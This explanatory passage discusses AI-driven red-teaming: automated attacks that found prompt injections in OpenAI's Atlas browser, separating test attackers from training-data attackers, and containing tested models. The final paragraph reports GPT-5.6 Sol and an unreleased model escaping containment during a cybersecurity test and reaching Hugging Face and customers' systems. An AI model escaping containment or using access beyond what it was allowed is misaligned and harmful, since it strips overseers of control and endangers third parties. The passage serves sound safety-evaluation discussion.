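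This argument holds when the attacker finds weaknesses that simpler methods miss and the developer can fix them before anyone else finds them. For example, OpenAI says its automated red-teaming of ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, uncovered a new class of prompt injections, and that it responded with a security update that included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. But when GPT-5.5 finds the same weaknesses as GPT-Red, the specialised attacker adds risk with little benefit.

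The attacker used for testing should also differ from the one that supplied the training data. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with its latest internal attackers and with jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The old jailbreaks can show whether past weaknesses have returned, and the internal attackers can search for new ones. But if closely related attackers also wrote the training data, human red-teamers and attackers from other developers provide a more independent check.

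Finally, developers must be able to contain the models they test. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped containment during a cybersecurity test. They reached the public internet and gained access to the model-hosting site Hugging Face and to customers' systems on other services.
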